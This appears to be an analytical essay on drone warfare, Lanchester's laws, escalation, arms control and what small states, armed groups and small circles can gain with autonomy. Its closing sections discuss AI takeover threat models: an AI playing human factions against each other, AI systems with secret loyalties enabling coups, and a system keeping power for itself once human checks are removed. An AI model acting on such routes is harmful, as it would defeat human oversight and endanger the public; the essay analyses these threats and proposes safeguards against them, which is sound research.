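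In a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. This would be difficult in reality because, as Altmann and Sauer point out, autonomous and remotely controlled weapons may look identical from the outside. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis, and that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. However, the players did not think that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones necessarily weakened a country's commitment to its allies.

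RAND describes this work as exploratory, and a wargame can show that something might happen but not how likely it is. In a more recent wargame, AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) concludes that the causes of escalation by AI are still unknown.

Horowitz also gives reasons why the danger may be smaller. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and armed forces want important systems to work, so they have strong reasons to test them. Software that detected missiles sooner could give leaders more time to think. He expects a country's choices about automation to depend mainly on how confident it is that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. The more confident it is, the less reason it has to automate in dangerous ways.

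Large numbers of drones could weaken that confidence by tracking mobile missile launchers, though destroying every launcher would be very difficult. An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each of 50 launchers would have only an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. Altmann and Sauer reply that the possibility of such an attack would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous, even if neither side trusted it to succeed.

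### Lost drones and lost crews

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the crew made the difference. National security professionals played through the loss of an American military aircraft, and Lin-Greenberg randomly varied whether it was a drone.

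The results supported what he calls "remote-controlled restraint". The loss of a drone gives leaders less reason to weaken the enemy's forces and causes less anger, so they retaliate less. A survey experiment with military officers had similar results. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone, Donald Trump said that a crew on board would have made a big difference to his reaction.

Incidents may also become more frequent when less is at stake, as MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* notes. If leaders would risk ten incidents with crewed aircraft, each with a 6 percent chance of escalating, but 30 with drones, each with a 2 percent chance, the expected number of escalations would be 0.6 in both cases. Whether drones make crises safer overall therefore depends on how many more incidents they cause, which the wargames did not measure.

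Most of the evidence also comes from cases in which countries that still had large crewed forces lost single drones. A country that relied on 1,000 drones for its defence could not ignore the loss of several hundred, even if nobody died. In the wargames, people had time to choose how to respond, which they might not have in the encounters that Altmann and Sauer describe.

The prospect of fewer casualties might also make leaders more willing to start a war. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, uses game theory to model a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefit of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and in a hypothetical scenario, robotic technology had no significant effect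 on Russian public support for a military intervention.

### Whether drones get through

Altmann and Sauer also expect swarms to make surprise attacks more attractive, because swarms would be cheap and hard to defend against. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) examined whether existing drones favour the attacker. It considered drones weighing more than 600 kg at take-off, and tested the belief that small size, low speed and low altitude help them avoid detection.

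They found little support for it against modern air defences that combine many radars, missiles and aircraft. These drones are not especially small. The Bayraktar TB2 has a wingspan of 12 metres, compared with 9.5 metres for an F-16. The strength of a radar echo also depends heavily on the aircraft's shape and the radar's frequency. Operators can adjust radars that ignore slow objects, and radars on masts, hills or aircraft can detect lower-flying drones.

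Calcara and colleagues also distinguish between changes that make attacking somewhat easier and changes that make it easy. If a drone flies at 300 km/h, cutting the detection range from 300 km to 200 km reduces the defender's warning time from 60 minutes to 40, which is probably still enough. Cutting the range from 130 km to 30 km reduces the warning time from 26 minutes to six, which may be too little. Calcara and colleagues caution against predicting that future drones will have the advantage, because air defences will improve too.

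Their weight limit excludes the small drones used at the front and also the Shahed, which weighs roughly a third as much as the smallest drones they considered. Their argument therefore applies best to reusable aircraft like the 300 and the 950. Still, Ukraine's success against slow Shaheds and its partial recovery against jets support their broader point that analysts should consider improvements in attack and defence together.

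In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn suggests two further reasons why autonomy might favour defence. A defender can prepare the battlefield to confuse the attacker's software, and its weapons may be cheaper because they do not have to travel far. But cheap defences might also help an aggressor hold territory it has just seized.

### Planning on the square law

On 17 March 2026 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, published an article that used the square law to argue that drone swarms could win through quantity. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarises the article's argument that cheap, mass-produced drones could partly replace expensive high-performance weapons, but only if logistics kept units supplied with them. The article adds that drones do not tire or suffer stress, but that people remain essential for judging strategy, planning and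 handling surprises.

The article gives its authors' views and does not show that China has adopted them as policy. McCauley thinks these views could lead China to give costly aircraft and ships lower priority, which would force its rivals to spend more on cheap defences against swarms. He also notes that insisting on human control could limit what autonomous systems achieve. China might then gain numbers without much speed.

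RAND had used the same law in January to argue that the United States should make more use of mass. If both countries planned using the law, each would have a strong reason to seek a small lead. Suppose both start with 1,000 drones and take turns building enough to lead by 10 percent. After eight turns, the leader has about 2,140 drones, and its lead is still 10 percent. Each new lead is as tempting as the last, because under the square law a side with a 10 percent lead always wins with about 42 percent of its force left.

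Planning on the wrong equation could be worse. The linear law fitted the Battle of Britain data better than the square law did, and hiding or long distances could make it fit drone combat better too. If the linear law held, a government that attacked 1,000 drones with 1,100, expecting from the square law to have 458 left, would have only 100. Both sides would also have spent too much on numbers and too little on better drones.

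A shared belief in the square law could instead prevent some wars. If both governments agreed that 1,100 drones would beat 1,000, the weaker one might give way without a fight. But they would also have to agree on how many drones each side had and how good they were. Drones in storage are easy to hide, and software can change a drone's quality without changing how it looks.

### Limits on numbers and speed

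The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe aimed to balance forces at lower levels so that neither side could launch a surprise attack. Equal cuts to drone forces could have the opposite effect in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. If both sides cut their forces from 500 units to 250, 100 attackers would break through instead of none. Limiting only attacking drones would avoid this problem, but inspectors would need a reliable way to tell them from defensive ones. Counting the attacking drones would also be hard, because countries now make drones by the million.

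Altmann and Sauer think counting weapons is useless for controlling autonomy, because a country could change a weapon's software back within minutes of an inspection. They propose banning weapons that select and attack targets without human control, partly to stop combat from becoming too fast for people to intervene. Each weapon would keep secure records of its sensor data and the commands people gave it, which investigators could examine after a suspected violation.

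They also discuss a narrower agreement to limit or prevent encounters between autonomous swarms and to rule out autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons, but they doubt that states would accept the loss of military capability. A minimum distance between swarms might be easier to accept and would give people time to check an alarm. A drone flying at 180 km/h takes about 17 minutes to cover 50 km, but a jet at 600 km/h takes only five, so faster drones would require a greater distance.

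Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea. Countries would share information about their deployments of autonomous systems to reduce the risk that an accident escalates. Breaking Defense describes a tabletop game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, in which participants considered safety rules for encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused, or agreed and then broke them.

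## What small actors can and cannot gain

A force outnumbered ten to one needs units 100 times as effective as its opponent's to tie under the square law, and ten times as effective under the linear law. With the exponent of 1.7 from Clark and colleagues' simulations, it needs units 50 times as effective. RAND estimates that one sophisticated opponent can expect a lead in quality over another of at most about nine to one, which is too small in all three cases.

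The smaller side can do better if its opponent arrives in separate groups. If 1,000 drones arrive in ten successive groups of 100, a force of 100 drones needs to be only ten times as effective per drone to match them, even under the square law. But this depends on the larger side coordinating badly.

Three kinds of small actor might try to overcome such odds: small states, armed groups, and small circles of people with privileged access to advanced AI or to a state's own forces. A small circle could try to take command of the larger force instead of defeating it.

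### What denial costs

Many small actors do not need to win. A small state may only want denial, which means making conquest too costly to be worth attempting. Suppose that 100 drones defend a country against 1,000 and fight until none of the 100 are left. The table gives how effective each defending drone must be, relative to an attacking one, to destroy a given share of the attackers:

| Share of attackers destroyed | Effectiveness needed, square law | Linear law |
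| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 19 | 1 |
| 30% | 51 | 3 |
| 50% | 75 | 5 |
| 100% | 100 | 10 |

With a ninefold advantage in quality, the 100 defenders would destroy 900 attackers under the linear law but only 46 under the square law. A small state therefore has good reason to avoid an open battle in which both sides can aim freely. It can instead hide and disperse its forces, or threaten things the attacker values outside the battle, such as refineries and airfields.

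Autonomy may make denial harder by making attackers more willing to accept losses. Lin-Greenberg found that leaders react less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. If that also holds for large losses, a government that would call off an invasion after losing 300 pilots might continue it after losing 300 drones.

### Small states: Azerbaijan and Ukraine

People often cite Azerbaijan's 44-day war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 as proof that drones can help a small state win. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian air defences, tanks and artillery, and regained much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s. The ceasefire left the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh under Armenian control, with Russian peacekeepers deployed there. Azerbaijan took it in a second, very short offensive in 2023, and nearly all the Armenian inhabitants fled.

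The 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war is good evidence that drones help against weak air defences. It gives little support to the idea that they let a smaller side beat a larger one, because Azerbaijan, though small by world standards, had about three times Armenia's population and a much larger military budget.

Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases in June 2025 was a clearer success for a weaker side. The security technologist Bruce Schneier put the price of the 117 drones at about $35,000 and the value of the aircraft at $7 billion, or $200,000 of damage for every dollar spent on drones (Schneier, 2025, *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*). The $35,000 leaves out the people involved and about a year and a half of preparation. The $7 billion was Ukraine's own estimate, and American officials thought the raid had hit about half as many aircraft as Ukraine claimed. But even if the whole operation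 cost $10 million and did a tenth of the claimed damage, Ukraine would still have destroyed $70 worth of aircraft for every dollar it spent.

The raid did not stop Russia's air campaign. Russia was launching about 5,300 Shaheds a month by that October, and the war was still going on 18 months after the raid. The raid also did not damage the submarines and land-based missiles that make up most of Russia's nuclear forces.

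One surprise attack on parked aircraft is not enough to support Max Boot's conclusion, in a Washington Post column that Schneier quotes, that spending on crewed weapons increasingly looks as wasteful as spending on cavalry in the 1930s. The raid did so much damage partly because Russia had put billions of dollars into a few bombers, of types it no longer builds. A large force of cheap drones is much less vulnerable to this kind of raid. If the same 117 drones had each destroyed a stored Geran-2, the damage would have been less than $6 million, and Russian factories could have replaced the losses within a day.

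### Armed groups: the Houthi campaign

The Houthis, an Iran-aligned movement, control Yemen's capital and much of its north and west. According to ACLED's *A Red Sea hall of mirrors* (2025), they carried out more than 520 attacks between October 2023 and June 2025, targeting at least 176 ships and striking Israeli territory 155 times. That is about 26 attacks a month, some involving several weapons. By comparison, Russia launched 26 long-range drones every three or four hours in June 2026.

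The effect was out of proportion to these numbers. Merchant traffic through the Red Sea fell by roughly half, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies study cited in MercoPress' *Western military pressure has been unable to stop Houthis attacks* (2024). ACLED finds that traffic hardly changed until 18 December 2023, when an influential insurance committee enlarged the area it considered high-risk. Traffic then dropped suddenly, and the cost of war-risk insurance rose by 900 percent over the following weeks. After that, traffic changed little whether the Houthis attacked more often, less often or not at all.

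Flights to Israel followed a similar pattern. They began to recover in December 2024 despite almost daily Houthi attacks, because most of the attacks failed. In May 2025, a single hit on Ben Gurion Airport led several airlines to suspend their flights. ACLED calls such successes "golden shots".

The Houthis were giving shipping companies a reason to take another route, not trying to destroy an opposing force, so neither of Lanchester's laws describes this. If a ship and its cargo are worth $100 million, a 1 percent chance of losing them costs the owner $1 million per voyage on average, and sailing around Africa may cost less. Governments with more at stake were harder to influence. USIP's *Houthi Explainer* notes that the attacks raised the Houthis' profile but failed to make Israel withdraw from Gaza.

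American air power did not decide the conflict either. ACLED counts 774 airstrike events in two US-led campaigns, which ended with a ceasefire in May 2025. Donald Trump said the Houthis had capitulated, while the Houthis celebrated the ceasefire as an American surrender. It covered only attacks between the Houthis and the United States, and the Houthis kept attacking Israel. Uddin judges in *What did Houthis achieve in 18 months of attacks* that the Houthis' campaign strengthened their military leverage but worsened their problems at home and abroad.

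The fighting has since grown. In July 2026 the Houthis declared a naval blockade of Saudi Arabia, and a truce that had largely held since 2022 collapsed. After they attacked Saudi oil installations that month, only 11 commodity ships passed through the Bab el-Mandeb strait in one day, the fewest in months (Tan, 2026, *Red Sea shipping slows after Houthi attack on Saudi Arabia, data shows*). On 29 November the Houthis accused Saudi Arabia of bombing their main port for fuel imports and threatened Saudi ports in return (Abouhassira and Tolba, 2026, *Houthis Threaten Saudi Red Sea Ports As Coalition Mounts 'Military Response'*). Later that day they claimed to have struck the port of Jeddah and two gas facilities, but Saudi Arabia had not confirmed the strikes when MarineLink reported the claim (MarineLink, 2026, *Houthis Claim Attacks on Saudi Arabia's Jeddah Port, Gas Facilities*).

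The Houthis can therefore hurt much richer opponents but cannot stop those opponents from hurting them. *From Disruption to Coercion*, a September 2026 brief from ICPS, concludes that military and diplomatic pressure has contained the Houthi threat without eliminating it, and that the group gained leverage at sea without a conventional navy. The Houthis are fairly large for a small actor, with an estimated 350,000 fighters, and they receive weapons from Iran.

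Syria is the best recent example of an armed group achieving much more. In December 2024 rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) overthrew the government in less than two weeks. *Austin Vernon on drones (from my email)* lists HTS alongside Azerbaijan and Burmese rebels as successful users of drones. Vernon argues that drones favour motivated groups over unmotivated ones, because building, adapting and flying them well takes skilled people who work closely together. He adds that corrupt or complacent organisations are more likely to break apart under attack.

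That explanation fits Syria, where much of the army stopped fighting. It also suggests that autonomy could make such victories rarer. If a government's soldiers gave up on it, its autonomous force would still not desert, so rebels would have to destroy, disable or gain control of that force.

### Surprise, software and growth

A surprise attack can make up for numbers if it destroys enough of the enemy before the main battle. Suppose each of the 100 drones is nine times as effective as each of the 1,000. Under the square law, the 100 can match 300 opponents, so the surprise attack would have to destroy the other 700. Under the linear law, they can match 900, so it would have to destroy only 100. In either case, the small side has to find the enemy's drones and win before replacements arrive. At Russia's rate of 200 drones a day, a country would replace 700 in three and a half days.

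A force can copy better software to every drone it owns. But a hundredfold lead is hard to get from accuracy alone. If half the enemy's shots already succeed, perfect accuracy is only twice as good. A small side would more plausibly need drones ten times as good at destroying opponents and ten times as hard to destroy, because these advantages multiply to 100. In Ukraine, autonomous navigation raised hit rates by a factor of 3.5 to eight, and only against ground targets.

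The lead would also have to last long enough to use. Russia's jet-powered drones lost much of their advantage within about three months. A small actor with a similar technical lead might have no more time than that before its opponent adapted, and less if the opponent could copy the software.

Catching up through faster industrial growth would take longer still. Deliveries to Ukraine's procurement agency rose 3.7-fold in a year, while Russia's drone output rose about 2.2-fold. These measures are not quite comparable, but they give a sense of what is possible in wartime. If a side started with a tenth of its opponent's output and grew at the Ukrainian rate while its opponent grew at the Russian rate, it would need a little over four years to catch up. It would also need materials and components that its opponent could not cut off.

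An opponent might use force to stop a small actor before it could catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that China might have an incentive to do this to the United States if the United States began to pull clearly ahead, and a small actor would be much easier to stop. The paper also raises the possibility that a non-state actor could build an automated military from scratch. The actor would have to keep its factories hidden or protected until it caught up, and factories are hard to hide.

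### The conquistadors

Small groups have sometimes conquered empires. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with around 1,000 European soldiers.

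Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains the conquistadors' success. He thinks 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, fully trained to use it, would probably not have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the conquistadors also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. He infers that an AI might take over with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning, perhaps by advising one human faction against another. He says he is not a historian and that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

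His own figures show how much Cortés relied on allies. In the final assault on the capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The Spanish made up at most a little over 1 percent of their own side, and the two armies may have been equal in size. If the 1,000 had faced 80,000 alone, they would have needed to be 80 times as effective under the linear law and 6,400 times under the square law. Pizarro took the Inca emperor hostage and gave orders through him. These cases are better evidence that a small group can gain control of large forces than that it can defeat them.

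A common objection is that disease explains much of the conquistadors' success. In the discussion below the essay, Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies and played no part in Afonso's success. He is right about Afonso, but Afonso took ports rather than empires, which is more like controlling a shipping lane than gaining a decisive advantage. The Spanish did not fully dominate Peru until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

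Another reader, Edo Arad, asked why such takeovers are not more common today. He suggested that powerful countries might punish an attempt, that people in power may not want the risk, and that there may be little economic value to gain. Governments today also know far more about foreign weapons and intentions than the Aztecs and Incas knew about the Spanish. A small actor with AI would need to achieve similar surprise against opponents who also used AI.

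### Small circles and automated forces

People who seize a state from within have usually needed many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep working. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson draws on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem in which officers try to join the side they expect to win. Officers who hesitate or refuse can therefore make a coup fail.

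Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone who helped build the systems could give them a secret loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or cyberattack. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a foreign enemy could take control of an automated military through a cyberattack, whereas most attacks can only disable a force.

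A state can make its drone force harder to seize by dividing control of it among independent authorities. Suppose a state has 1,000 identical drones under one system of command. Whoever gains control of that system has all 1,000, and no drones are left to resist with. If five independent authorities each control 200, a group that captures one of them faces the other 800, which have 16 times its strength under the square law and four times under the linear law. This protection fails if all five use the same software and that software contains a hidden loyalty.

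Dividing control may also weaken the force against a foreign enemy if the five groups coordinate so badly that they fight one after another. Davidson and his co-authors recommend other safeguards, including giving several independent parties access to powerful systems, auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, and prohibiting them from assisting coups.

Such a coup could succeed only if automated forces made up most of the state's military power, or could at least defeat the rest, which is not the case in any country today. The machines would also have to act together. Thousands of copies of an AI model would not necessarily do so, since they may have different information and instructions, and some might refuse. But copies of one model are probably more alike than the officers of an army, so a small group that could direct one copy might be able to direct most of them.

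The plotters would also have to trust the AI. Once they had removed the people who could check it, a system with aims of its own could keep power for itself. This risk should discourage well-informed plotters, but it also makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

A small group that seizes power must also keep it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not show that people would be permanently disempowered, because one must also explain why the available ways of correcting the concentration of power would fail. Courts, strikes, rival agencies and foreign governments have helped to reverse seizures of power. AI could weaken strikes if it did the strikers' jobs, but it would not give the new rulers control over other countries' forces. If a small group took over a state with 1,000 drones, a rival state with 10,000 would still outnumber it.

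No one has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the case for this danger rests on argument rather than past attempts. But a coup would avoid the main difficulty of the other routes, because the plotters would not need units 100 times as effective as their opponents'.

### Rising barriers to entry

Vernon expects it to become harder for a motivated group to start using drones successfully. The US military already has effective but expensive interceptors against small attacks. Fighting a large opponent takes enormous numbers of drones because so few flights succeed. He gives the example of Hamas, which had initial success against Israel on 7 October 2023 but lacked the stocks to defend itself afterwards. If the pace of change slows, he expects the advantage to go to organisations large enough to have AI targeting, real factories and specialised components.

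Interception rates in Ukraine show how much a better defence could raise the number of drones a small group needs. If a group launched 26 drones a month against a defence that stopped 52 percent of them, as Ukraine did with jet-powered drones in August 2026, about 12 would get through. If the defence stopped 95 percent, as Ukraine did with Shaheds in May 2026, one or two would get through, and the group would have to launch about 250 a month to get 12 through. Larger forces may also have an advantage in data, because a force that flies thousands of missions a day can collect far more material for improving its targeting software than one that flies a few dozen a month.

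Even large countries have trouble obtaining components, as Russia's reliance on Chinese jet engines shows. A small actor can sometimes get them from a sponsor. ICPS describes the Houthis as enabled but not controlled by Iran, and reports that smugglers keep supplying them with weapons and parts. Software may be easier to obtain than engines, because a sponsor can copy it at almost no cost and a thief can steal it without moving any physical goods.

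Vernon's prediction also depends on the pace of change slowing, and in Ukraine it has not. Even if he is right, higher barriers would do more to stop small actors from winning long wars than from causing expensive disruption. The Houthis had stopped attacking merchant ships by December 2024, but ACLED found that traffic through the Red Sea had not recovered the following spring. Insurance premiums take two or three months of sustained calm to return to normal, and many shipowners preferred to keep sailing around Africa.
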